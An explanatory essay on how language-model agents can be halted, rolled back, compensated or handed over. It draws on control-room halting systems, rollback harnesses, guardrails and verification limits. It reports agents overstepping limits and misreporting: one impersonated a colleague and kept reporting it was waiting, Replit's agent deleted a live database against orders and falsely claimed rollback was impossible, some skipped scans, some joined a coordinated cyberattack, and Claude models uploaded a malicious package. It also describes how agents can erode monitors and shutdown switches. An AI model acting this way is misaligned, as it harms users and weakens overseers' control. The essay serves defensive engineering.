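A robot that learns to return to where it started mostly needs to control where its own body ends up. A language-model agent acts on other people's computers, money and attention, so returning the agent to its starting state may leave most of the damage in place.

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers add a program, usually called a harness, that reads the text, carries out any commands in it and feeds the results back to the model. The model then writes its next command, and so on until the agent finishes the job or reaches a limit. These commands, known as tool calls, can edit files, run programs, send messages or spend money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists long runs of decisions with side effects as one way such agents differ from a model that answers one question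 at a time.

A language-model agent's state includes its files and notes, the programs it has started, the databases it has changed, and what people have read because of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company that shows how these can become inconsistent. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

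Such an agent has four possible fallbacks:

- *Halting* stops the agent where it is. Here that would end the waiting but leave the account with the wrong name.
- *Rollback* restores a recorded earlier state of a computer system. Restoring the agent's own files and notes would let it start again, but the chat server would still have the wrong name.
- *Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as changing the name back and telling the colleague to ignore the message.
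- *Handover* passes the job to a person or to a simpler system, which then has to work out what happened.

### Halting

An operator can nearly always stop a model from producing more text, because the harness runs outside the model and can stop calling it. Whether stopping leaves a safe state depends on the job. The invariance test requires the agent's surroundings to stay acceptable with nobody attending to them. An agent that was summarising documents passes easily. But if it was moving a company's customer records between two systems, both may be left with incomplete records.

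Stopping the model doesn't stop what it has started. A script may still be deleting files, a payment may be scheduled for midnight, and a rented server costs money by the hour. To halt the whole job, somebody has to end any running programs, cancel the scheduled actions and revoke the agent's passwords. That requires a list of everything the agent started, which the harness has to keep from the beginning.

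### How much an agent can do in 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a central halting system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that runs a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the same figure in its coverage of *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November 2026 account of its precautions from training to release.

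*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious enough problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. A cache of earlier permissions can delay the refusal, and OpenAI is working to remove that delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

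The original Simplex design had no such protection if its decision module crashed. Refusing everything suits research, where a stopped training run wastes money but doesn't leave customers without a service. OpenAI has separate arrangements for its public products.

In 35 seconds, an agent that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) a second could issue about 35 commands of 100 tokens each, if its tools responded instantly. A single command can publish a password or delete a database. It can also start a program that keeps copying files even after the model's output is cut off. Over a one-gigabit connection, that program could send more than 4 gigabytes in 35 seconds.

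The 35 seconds also start only after a person or a monitor decides to intervene. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the rules OpenAI announced in August 2026 give staff up to 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is false before the company halts the process. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue 180 in that time, and three or four more before the halt takes effect.

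A halt that may come half an hour late is a sound fallback only if nothing the agent can do in half an hour is unacceptable. OpenAI tries to achieve this mainly through isolation. 日本時事新聞 reports that training takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. In a sealed environment, most of those 180 commands can damage only the environment itself, but an agent with a company's email account and payment card isn't isolated in this way.

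### Rollback

When everything an agent has affected is on one computer, rollback can undo a mistake almost completely. Engineers build rollback from snapshots, which record all the files at one moment. Snapshots take up little space on modern storage systems, which keep the old versions of only the parts that change afterwards. Many databases also log every change, so an administrator can restore them to a chosen minute.

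A snapshot has to cover the agent's notes as well as its files. If engineers restore only the files, the agent will carry on as if its lost work still existed. If they restore notes saved before a payment went out, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. Wang and colleagues review a security study that caused double payments this way, as part of an analysis of five systems for saving and restoring agents. Rollback can also bring back a permission that somebody has since withdrawn.

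*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds rollback into a harness that defends agents against malicious instructions. The harness saves a snapshot of the files and the agent's memory every few steps. Before each tool call, it checks for signs of danger using fixed rules, then sends doubtful calls to a second language model. If that model classifies a call as the result of an attacker's instructions, the harness blocks the call and restores the latest snapshot.

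After one confirmed attack, the harness takes away the agent's destructive tools, such as those that delete databases. After further attacks it also removes network access, then the ability to run programs, and finally everything except reading. A run of safe actions, for example five, restores one level of access.

The test used 200 tasks from a safety benchmark, each run with no attack and with each of five kinds of attack. With the model DeepSeek-Chat in a simple agent loop, the harness reduced the rate of unsafe behavior from 51% to 29%, and the agent gave a meaningful response to 94% of tasks, compared with 95% without the harness. When a second agent reviewed the first one's actions, the response rate dropped more, from 87% to 78%. The tools were simulated, and the results are for the whole harness, so they don't show how much rollback contributed.

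The latest snapshot may also be too recent. Suppose the harness takes one every five steps, a malicious instruction gets into the agent's notes at step 3, and the alarm goes off at step 8. The snapshot from step 5 already contains the instruction, so the agent will read it again after the rollback. This may partly explain why agents that build up a long-term memory still behaved unsafely in about 56% of the tests with forged conversation history.

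A rollback may not fix ordinary mistakes either. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to information the agents shared.

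The language model Claude judged each run from its written record, and nobody reran the agents to test the judgments. The share of runs that rollback could fix may well be lower in practice. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents hadn't changed any shared or outside system, but an agent that sends emails and makes payments will have made more such changes.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

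The fallback existed and the state was recoverable, but the agent said otherwise. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding the records by hand. The opposite error would be worse, because an agent that wrongly reports a working backup may then delete the only copy.

A fallback check therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it can undo. The harness can check that the snapshot exists, and engineers can test it by restoring it to a spare machine. Replit's chief executive said the company would separate the databases its agent uses for development from those holding live data. This separation helps more than a better answer from the agent about rollback would, because a mistaken command then reaches only a test copy.

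### Effects on other people's systems

Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer can't reverse a payment, because the snapshot doesn't include the bank's computer. The agent has to offset the payment by asking for a refund, which is called compensation. Since the 1980s, database engineers have organised compensation using a *saga*, a series of steps in which each has a compensating step prepared in advance. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

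Each cancellation can also fail. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five cancellations for a five-step saga succeed only 77% of the time. Even successful cancellations may leave the traveller with cancellation fees, bank charges and no flight.

The harness has to record a compensating action before the agent takes the original action, while the necessary information still exists. For example, changing an account's name back requires knowing the old name. GoEX, a 2024 design from the University of California, Berkeley, was an early system of this kind for language models. It pairs commands with commands that reverse them, so that a person can review the result and then decide whether to keep it. When a command can't be reversed, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access.

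STRATUS, a 2025 system, uses a team of agents to repair faults in cloud computing services. The agents run a limited batch of commands, then compare the service's condition with what it was before. If it has got worse, they undo the batch and try something else. On two benchmarks, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, partly because a wrong first attempt no longer ruined the second. This method guarantees that the service ends up no worse than it started, provided the undo works and nobody else changes the service in the meantime. The starting state is a weak kind of safe state, since the service was already failing.

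Wang and colleagues describe a newer system, Planarian, that combines the two methods. It takes snapshots of the local computer, records compensating actions for remote changes, and uses both to roll back.

Before an agent can compensate for an action, it has to know whether the action happened. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer \$1,200. The service takes the money, but the network fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives only an error message, which would look the same if the charge had failed. Trying again could charge the customer twice, but if the charge did fail, not trying again would leave the customer uncharged.

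*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 office tasks, such as renewing subscriptions and transferring money. Each trial was run once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs, but in those trials they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. Plain retrying produced a duplicate effect in 53% of all trials.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so the service can recognise and ignore a repeat. The agent can then retry safely whether or not the first attempt worked. The table gives the share of trials in which the agents recovered, counting only trials in which they could do the task normally.

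| Task | Plain retry | Retry with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a subscription | 40% | 100% |
| Transfer money | 65% | 100% |
| Change a database's structure | 52% | 73% |
| Renew a service agreement | 0% | 0% |

Only three of the 12 services recognised keys, but keys worked perfectly with those three. In the database task, the database itself rejected repeats of the same change. In five tasks where nothing blocked a repeat, plain retrying duplicated the effect in all 400 trials. A journal kept on the agent's own computer hardly helped, because it recorded that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had acted on it.

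The main study used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault in newer commercial models. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike ordinary software, writes the request afresh on each attempt, so the wording may change, and a key calculated from the first version may not match one calculated from the second.

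Engineers can avoid some of these problems by *staging*, or holding outward actions until they have been checked. Cordon, another system in the review by Wang and colleagues, lets the agent work on a private copy and puts its messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It checks these actions together before releasing them. Until then, rolling back only requires emptying the outbox.

Staging works until the agent needs a reply. The agent looking for Alex Turner couldn't have continued with its question still in an outbox, because its next step depended on the answer. In a job made up of conversations, an agent may be able to stage only one message at a time.

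### Handing over

An agent can always stop and ask a person for help, but this is a safe fallback only if the situation stays acceptable until somebody answers. Waymo's taxis waited in the middle of junctions when too many of them asked for help at once, and office agents could create a similar backlog. If 100 agents each ask one question an hour and a careful answer takes five minutes, the company needs more than eight people who do nothing but answer questions.

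Companies currently have people supervise agents closely. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Reviewers can still miss problems. In another experiment they cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but overlooked hidden faults, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of what might be wrong. Human review could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 failed runs, but it was never the most direct remedy.

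The amount of reviewing also depends on whether a system is less confident about the answers it gets wrong. The review by Wang and colleagues includes a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to check 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's.

The job can instead pass to a simpler system, such as a fixed script, an older model or, as in Lin and colleagues' work, the same agent with fewer tools. Like a Simplex baseline controller, the simpler system has to cope with the state it inherits. An agent that can only read files is unlikely to do further damage, but it also can't send a correction, cancel an order or change a leaked password. If the harness removes network access before compensation is complete, the agent can't finish it.

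### Secrets, emails and migrations

None of the four fallbacks makes a leaked secret private again. If the secret is a password, somebody can replace it so that the leaked one stops working, but an intruder keeps any data copied in the meantime. A patient's diagnosis can't be replaced, so the agent can only be safe by never sending it. A fallback check would therefore have to reject the action before it happens.

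How far an agent can undo a sent email varies more. Some mail systems can recall a message within the same organisation, and many can delay sending for a few seconds, which is a short form of staging. Once an email has gone out and can't be recalled, the agent can still send a correction. That is usually enough if the email gave a wrong meeting time, but not if it told a supplier to ship 10,000 parts and the lorries have left.

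Carrying on with a half-finished migration may be safer than stopping. Suppose an agent is converting a shop's database to a new format and fails halfway. Neither the old website nor the new one can read the whole database, so halting leaves the shop closed. Rolling back to a snapshot works if the shop has taken no orders since then, but if it has taken 30 a minute for 20 minutes, the rollback erases 600 orders. Sah and colleagues report that plain retrying, keys on individual requests and the local journal all performed very badly in tasks where the fault came partway through a change.

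Experienced engineers avoid this state by adding the new format beside the old one. They copy the data into the new format while the website keeps both versions up to date, switch to the new version, and delete the old one only after it has gone unused for a while. At every stage before the deletion, the shop works and can switch back to the old version. An agent could follow the same procedure, and checking for a fallback at each stage would be easy. The foresight is needed when designing the procedure, as it is when designing a hard shoulder or a reactor's cooling tank.

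### Recovering without the protection

An agent that works around a failed step may lose the protection that step provided. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a report for confidential information before uploading it. If the scanner is out of service, the agent may upload the report another way without scanning it. The user gets what they asked for and may not notice that the scan was skipped.

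The experiment tested seven language models on 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries. It made a protective step, such as a scan or a backup, fail in some runs and random steps fail in others. Among runs that ended normally, a protection was lost in 41 of 249 (16%) when the protective step failed and in 9 of 247 (4%) when the fault was random. The agent still completed the task in 39 of those 50 runs, so a test that checked only the result would have counted them as successes.

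Sometimes the lost protection is the fallback itself. If the backup service fails and the agent edits the file anyway, it can no longer recover the original, even if the edit is perfect. Making the backup afterwards doesn't help, because the copy contains the edited version.

In a further study, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which the agent kept planning unprotected actions even after a genuine report that the check had failed. An attacker could exploit this without sending the agent any instructions, for example by using up the quota that the scanner shares with other programs so that the check fails.

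Their remedy, ARGUS, attaches the condition to the effect rather than to a particular series of steps. Whichever route the agent takes, any tool that uploads the file needs proof that a scan has covered the file's current contents. ARGUS tests a replacement plan in an isolated environment, then checks the conditions again just before the real action, in case the file or the agent's permissions have changed. In a separate experiment, a third of the 864 runs had no enforcement, and all 97 losses of protection occurred in those runs.

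Blocking unsafe actions can leave the agent stuck, as it left the robots stuck, so ARGUS also helps the agent find a permitted alternative, such as a different scanner. When services failed, the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed with their protections intact was 22 percentage points higher with this help than with blocking alone. The benefit varied between models. ARGUS depends on someone listing the necessary conditions in advance, so an agent can still lose a protection that nobody listed.

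### When other people depend on the agent

An agent that answers a hospital's calls or approves card payments can't safely stop if nothing takes its place. Stopping it does more harm as more people rely on it, so its operator may become more reluctant to do so in an emergency, even with an off switch that works perfectly.

One proposal is for regulators to require working alternatives to widely used AI systems, much as hospitals must have backup power. For each important use, the provider would prepare and test a replacement, such as an older model, a narrower program or a team of people. Suppose a company uses a new model to watch for hackers, and the developer finds signs that copies of the model are helping organise an attack. The developer would redirect the company's requests to an older model, and the company would call in human specialists until the developer fixed the problem.

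The replacement has to be ready before the interruption does harm. A student can wait a day for an AI tutor, but a machine that controls medication may have to switch within seconds. Its replacement must already be running, which means paying for computers that sit idle most of the time.

Capacity is also a problem, because one faulty model may serve thousands of companies that would all need the alternative at once. A backup that works for one hospital may fail when every hospital in the country calls the same specialists.

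An older model may share the newer one's weakness, for example if the same trick gets past the safeguards of both. It also becomes a worse substitute each year, as companies give AI harder work and lose the staff who used to do it. After five years, the last model that people fully trust might be unable to do the job at all. A company can find out which tasks its backup can no longer handle by running on it for a day each year.

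The proposal covers only systems that somebody can switch off. If the dangerous copies are running on a criminal's computers, a provider can't halt them or redirect their users. Backups could still help indirectly by letting companies disconnect the services those copies are attacking.

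## Whether the check stays cheap for language-model agents

A snapshot, a refund or an older model is useful as a fallback only if it's possible to check, before each action, that the fallback would still work afterwards. For a car, this check requires simulating one stop.

The check could well stay almost as simple for an AI agent, because it still only has to predict the effects of one action and one fallback. If the tools stay the same, a more capable agent doesn't make those effects any harder to predict.

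Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made this argument part of a research plan for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The plan's main aim was a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to do a job only with proof that its chance of causing serious harm was below a set limit. Proving this about a large neural network is hard, and one of the three routes Dalrymple suggested was Black-Box Simplex. Before every action, a verifier would certify that a backup controller could very likely still recover, so nobody would have to verify the network itself.

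In a later text from the same year, Dalrymple adds that checking during operation is particularly useful when proving every case in advance would take exponential computation.

ARIA has since cancelled the part of the plan that would have developed such AI systems, and moved its £18 million to other work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had progressed so fast that improving the programme's mathematical tools would achieve more than building specialised AI to use them. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the second reason that international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still lists a main controller with a monitor and a backup as a possible application.

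Neither reason is evidence against the fallback check. But the cancelled work included training a high-performance policy alongside a backup, which would have been the programme's most direct test of the idea.

### Objections about the model of the world

ARIA's plan belongs to a family of proposals, called Guaranteed Safe AI, to check an AI system's outputs against a mathematical model of its surroundings. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers the main objections to these proposals.

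One objection is that a proof about a model isn't a proof about the world. The critic Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing itself. According to the essay, though, a model can be inexact and still sound. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right at any temperature below 50. A monitor can also compare measurements with the model's predictions and switch to the backup if they disagree.

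The monitor helps only if the disagreement shows up early enough. A car may not detect that a road is slippery until it brakes, and by then it may not have room to stop. A sound model can also be very cautious. The essay's example is a test for dangerous viruses that would reject any genetic sequence whose proteins might help something enter human cells. The test wouldn't require simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

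Another objection is that guarantees may be possible only over short periods. In response, the essay cites Black-Box Simplex, where the verifier only has to show that the system stays recoverable over the next couple of steps. This is a good answer if somebody has already worked out which states are recoverable. Otherwise the check has to cover the whole fallback, which may last seconds for a car but weeks for a company recalling a faulty product.

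Critics also doubt that anyone can define safety in an open world. According to the essay, engineers only have to define acceptable states for one setting and check that the backup can return to them. That is less work than defining everything people value, but it leaves out any harm nobody listed, such as driving through a street closed for a party.

According to the essay, the approach works best where the science is solid and small disturbances don't grow out of control, as in power grids and supply chains. The essay describes it as unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular people will do. Both limits seem to apply to office agents, which spend much of their time writing to particular people.

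### A power grid with a trusted simulator

The grid is a good test of the optimistic case. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for a language-model agent that controls a small simulated grid. Some power lines are already overloaded when the agent starts, and fixing them takes several actions, so the check can't require the grid to be fully acceptable after each action.

When the agent proposes a command, the program makes a copy of the simulator, carries out the command there and calculates the new power flows. Let $\sigma_i$ be the overload on line $i$ before the command and $\sigma_i'$ the overload after it, with zero meaning none. The program accepts a valid command if

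$$\sigma_i'\le\max(1.05\,\sigma_i,\ \sigma_i+0.001)\ \text{ where } \sigma_i>0,\qquad \sigma_i'=0\ \text{ where } \sigma_i=0$$

A command may not overload any additional line or make an existing overload more than slightly worse. If the program rejects the command, the real grid doesn't change and the agent tries again, with up to three proposals at each of eight steps.

A simpler check would require only that the total overload fall, but it could accept a command that nearly doubles the overload on one line. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and a command changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. Zhou and colleagues prove that any check based on a single score will accept some step that creates an overload or makes one worse.

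They compared several checks, first on three situations and then on all 24 in their benchmark, with repeated runs of each.

| Condition for accepting a command | Recoveries, three situations | Recoveries, all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No overloads left at all | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload rises by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded lines | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| SiLR's full condition | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

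Without the check, the agent recovered in only one of the 21 runs. Each check took between 17.5 and 30 milliseconds on one processor core, far less time than the language model took to write a proposal.

The check doesn't rely on the language model's stated reasons. Even if an attacker rewrites the model's instructions and everything it observes, the accepted commands can't overload a new line. In a harder test with two kinds of limit, Zhou and colleagues examined 42,410 unsafe commands. A check for new violations alone accepted 63.2% of them, while the full check accepted none.

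These tests are strong evidence that a check can be fast and independent of the agent, but the check's predictions were perfect because the simulator that made them also served as the "real" grid. On an actual grid, a line might fail or a cloud might cut solar output between the check and the command.

SiLR also isn't a full fallback check, because it looks only one step ahead and has no fallback policy. It prevents the agent from making the overloads much worse at each step, but it doesn't establish that there is a way out. The researchers chose situations where a conventional planner could find one. The small worsening SiLR allows can also build up, so at 5% a step, an overload could grow by nearly half over eight steps.

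Adding a fallback would not make the check slow. If operators had a standard ten-step procedure for relieving the grid, simulating the proposed command and then the procedure would take at most about a third of a second. Building a simulator that people can trust takes more work, but grid operators already use such simulators to study power flows before they act.

### Judging whether an action can be undone

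An agent with a browser, an email account and a payment card has no such simulator. Engineers can first try a command on a copy of the agent's computer, but they can't run the same kind of test to see how a customer will respond to its email.

One substitute is to have a language model predict whether an action can be undone. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models understand the effects of actions in mobile apps, including whether people can reverse them. The models did better with a detailed classification of possible effects but were still unreliable on the subtler categories. Replit's agent misjudged whether an action could be undone when it wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible.

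Even a model that is good at spotting irreversible actions would leave a lot of risk in a long job. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which can't be undone, and the model correctly classifies each action as reversible or irreversible 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten. It would also raise about 50 false alarms, each of which may need a person's attention.

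Some checks for a safe fallback require no judgment. Before the agent deletes a file, the harness can look for a working backup. For payments, an engineer can find out once whether the bank allows refunds, and the harness can apply the answer to every payment. The check still takes little work if engineers classify tools in advance by whether their actions can be undone and treat any unfamiliar action as irreversible, but the agent will then stop often in unfamiliar work.

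### Learned guardrails and written rules

A learned prediction can also cover a longer chain of events. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) apply control theory to AI agents. The group includes Bajcsy and Fisac, who had proposed extending safety filters to chatbots a year earlier. They object that most guardrails make an agent refuse to act when they classify its output as harmful, although refusing is not always safe. If an assistant stops responding while driving a car, the car keeps moving.

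Their guardrail monitors each proposed action and replaces a risky one with a safer one. To train it, they use a form of reinforcement learning that focuses on avoiding failure. Such methods typically estimate a value like

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

where $h(x)$ is the safety margin now and $f(x,u)$ is the next state after action $u$. This is the number that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes, the smallest margin left even with the best possible actions, in a form that a neural network can learn. Here the network works with the AI model's internal representation of the situation instead of a list of positions and speeds.

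Training the network takes a lot of practice, but each check afterwards only requires running it. In simulated driving and online shopping, the guardrail steered agents away from outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy while still letting them do their tasks. However, both tests had a simulator to practise in. The method reduces the computation needed to use a model of the surroundings, but somebody still has to supply that model or enough experience to learn one. The network's answers also lack the guarantee that an exact simulation gives.

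AgentSpec, a language for writing safety rules for agents, takes much less computation. A rule specifies an event that triggers it, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. For example, a company could require its agent to ask before making any payment over \$500.

Rules like this test whether the proposed action meets a written condition, not whether the company could recover afterwards. The agent could make 20 payments of \$499, all within the rule, and leave too little money for wages. An engineer could write a better rule that keeps a minimum balance, but only by working out beforehand how much money the company would need in order to recover. Zhou and colleagues make a related criticism of AgentSpec and similar systems, which rely on the agent starting in a safe state and so don't help much when something has already gone wrong.

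### Two results about what nobody can verify

Two theoretical papers prove limits on what any program can determine about an agent's safety. Most of these results concern verifying the whole agent, which a fallback check doesn't attempt, so they don't rule out an easy check.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that can run programs as tools. Suppose it runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the harmless program will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. The safety of such agents is therefore undecidable, meaning that no program can judge it correctly in every case.

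Real agents have limited memory, and their tools have time limits. With enough limits of this kind, a verifier can decide the question by running the agent until it stops or repeats itself. But if the agent's memory holds $L$ entries and each can take $B+1$ values, a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine

$$(B+1)^L+L-1$$

different memories. With ten entries of 100 values each, that is more than $10^{20}$. Reading the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning without chance.

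*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a similar limit for corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent stays open to correction and shutdown. No program can determine, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes, so predicting whether it will misbehave would again require solving the halting problem.

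Nayebi also finds that a verifier can answer the question efficiently with randomised tests when the number of steps is fixed. In practice, such tests can limit a risk but not rule it out, because random samples can miss rare events.

Both results on whole agents matter to a company that wants to certify an agent before release. A fallback check tests only whether one action, followed by one fallback with a time limit, ends in the safe set. It doesn't depend on the agent's later choices, and it rejects the action if the simulation runs out of time. Nayebi's result for a fixed number of steps is closer to this check, but it still covers everything the agent might do in those steps.

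One of Franco and Gershenson's results does apply to single actions. They prove that no guardrail can block every program with a particular harmful behavior and let every other program through. A guardrail can still block all the harmful programs if it also blocks some harmless ones, as a cautious fallback check does. For example, the harness could run each new program for up to ten seconds in an isolated copy of the computer. If the program finished and the result was acceptable, the harness would continue from the tested copy. The time limit would reject harmless programs that take longer than ten seconds, but the harness wouldn't have to solve the halting problem.

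Franco and Gershenson also prove that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of the tools can run any code the agent writes. Most coding agents have such a tool. The check then has to examine what the code does to the computer, because the tool's name gives almost no information about that.

Two agents that are each safe alone can be dangerous together, for instance if one acts harmfully only after receiving a particular message from the other. Franco and Gershenson describe a hacking incident in which one agent set up an unauthorised message board. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 90% of those active on it took part in a coordinated cyberattack. Checking each agent separately can miss this kind of danger, as it did with Waymo's stalled taxis, because the danger depends on what the other agents are doing.

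### When the surroundings are not what they seem

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

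In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

A fallback check that relied on the same description would probably have approved the upload, because testers can always delete everything in a simulation and start again. On the public internet, strangers may download a package before anyone removes it. Looking further ahead would not have corrected the error, because the prediction would still have started from the wrong state. The same thing happened when Cruise's software misjudged where the pedestrian was.

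The harness therefore needs evidence of isolation that doesn't come from the test's instructions. It can regularly try to connect to an outside address and stop the test if the connection succeeds. Engineers can also run the test on machines with no physical connection to the internet. Both measures take little effort and don't require predicting what the agent will do.

Training models to give more weight to signs that a system is real would also help, but it can't replace isolation. A model in a hacking test is supposed to attack the systems it finds, and a good simulation looks real. If the model stopped at every sign that a system might be real, the testers would learn little about its abilities.

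### Agents that can affect their own check

A software agent may have access to the computers that store its snapshots, run its check or carry the order to stop, whereas a car's route planner can't tamper with the brakes or persuade someone else to. The agent could weaken these safeguards without bad intentions. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete old snapshots.

The state therefore has to include the check and the switch, and an action has to leave both working. Nayebi defines the switch as working in a given state if waiting for a person, and then receiving an order to stop, leads to shutdown. Testing this before each action is a fallback check with shutdown as the fallback.

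A switch can also become less useful without breaking, for example if people gradually stop watching. Nayebi represents this with a number $L_t$ between zero and one, where one means that people have lost control completely. A corrigible agent may take an action only if

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}\mid \text{action}]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}\mid \text{doing nothing}]$$

This is stricter than allowing a small loss each time. If every action could add 0.01 to $L_t$, a hundred approved actions could take it from zero to one. The rule also covers any agents the first one starts, since a switch that stops only the original may leave its copies running.

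The difficulty is measuring $L_t$. Nobody has a reliable model of how a year of helpful emails changes the attention people pay to an agent's next request. Predicting this effect could take more foresight than most of the agent's tasks require.

Engineers can avoid much of the prediction by keeping the check, the snapshots and the switch on separate systems that the agent has no permission to change. The harness then only has to confirm that the permissions are still in place. SiLR's guarantee depends on this kind of separation. The attacker may control everything the language model reads but can't alter the simulator or the checking program.

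A check can still make mistakes when an agent's permissions are limited, and an agent that tries again after every rejection tends to find them. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe proposals, with independent errors. If an agent makes 100 different unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. A more capable agent may also find the check's weak points faster, so the check may have to become more accurate as agents improve. This weakens the argument that a fallback check takes the same amount of work whatever agent it supervises. Limiting the number of attempts helps, as does switching to the fallback after repeated rejections.

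If a person does the checking, the agent's own messages can influence the decision. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a way to limit hidden influence of this kind. The verifier would accept an answer only with proof that it is the only correct one. The agent could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it almost no room to hide anything in its choice. This could work for some mathematical problems, but not for tasks like writing a business email, which has thousands of acceptable wordings.

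### Three tasks compared

The check needs much more foresight for some jobs than for others. The table shows how the four conditions for a guarantee apply to three jobs a language-model agent might do.

| Condition | Editing code in an isolated copy | Running a grid with a simulator | Negotiating by email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe set exists | Yes, the untouched original | Yes, while supply keeps matching demand | Partly, since the company can often walk away |
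| The fallback reaches it | Yes, by deleting the copy | Usually, with enough time and reserve power | Only until the other side accepts or learns a secret |
| The prediction covers what can happen | Almost nothing to predict | Well for power flows, less well for weather and breakdowns | Well for money owed, poorly for people's reactions |
| The check and switch always work | Yes, if they run outside the copy | Yes, if the agent can't change them | Less surely, if they depend on human reviewers |

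Editing code is the best case for the claim that safety needs less foresight than the task. The agent might spend ten hours rewriting a copy of a large program, with each decision depending on later ones, and the fallback would still be to delete the copy. The harness only has to confirm that the copy is isolated and the original is intact. The check gets harder when a company puts the new code into use. Restoring the old version may be easy after a change to a web page's colours but not after a change to how the company stores orders.

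When an agent runs a power grid, the check has to make real predictions, but these take a fraction of a second because the physics is well understood and the simulator already exists. Keeping the grid in its safe set requires continuous support, since the grid can't pause while somebody works out what went wrong. The fallback needs reserve power plants and trained operators. If the agent's plan uses up the reserves, the fallback no longer works, even though the grid may still look healthy on the simulator, so the check has to count the reserves too.

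When an agent negotiates by email, part of the check still takes little computation, even though nobody can simulate the person at the other end. Suppose the agent is buying one machine and sends a binding \$10,000 offer to each of five suppliers. It doesn't have to predict which of them will accept. It can assume that all five will, just as a driving check can assume that the car in front will brake as hard as it can. The company would then owe \$50,000 for five machines when it needs only one. The harness can add up the open offers and block any new offer that would take the total over budget.

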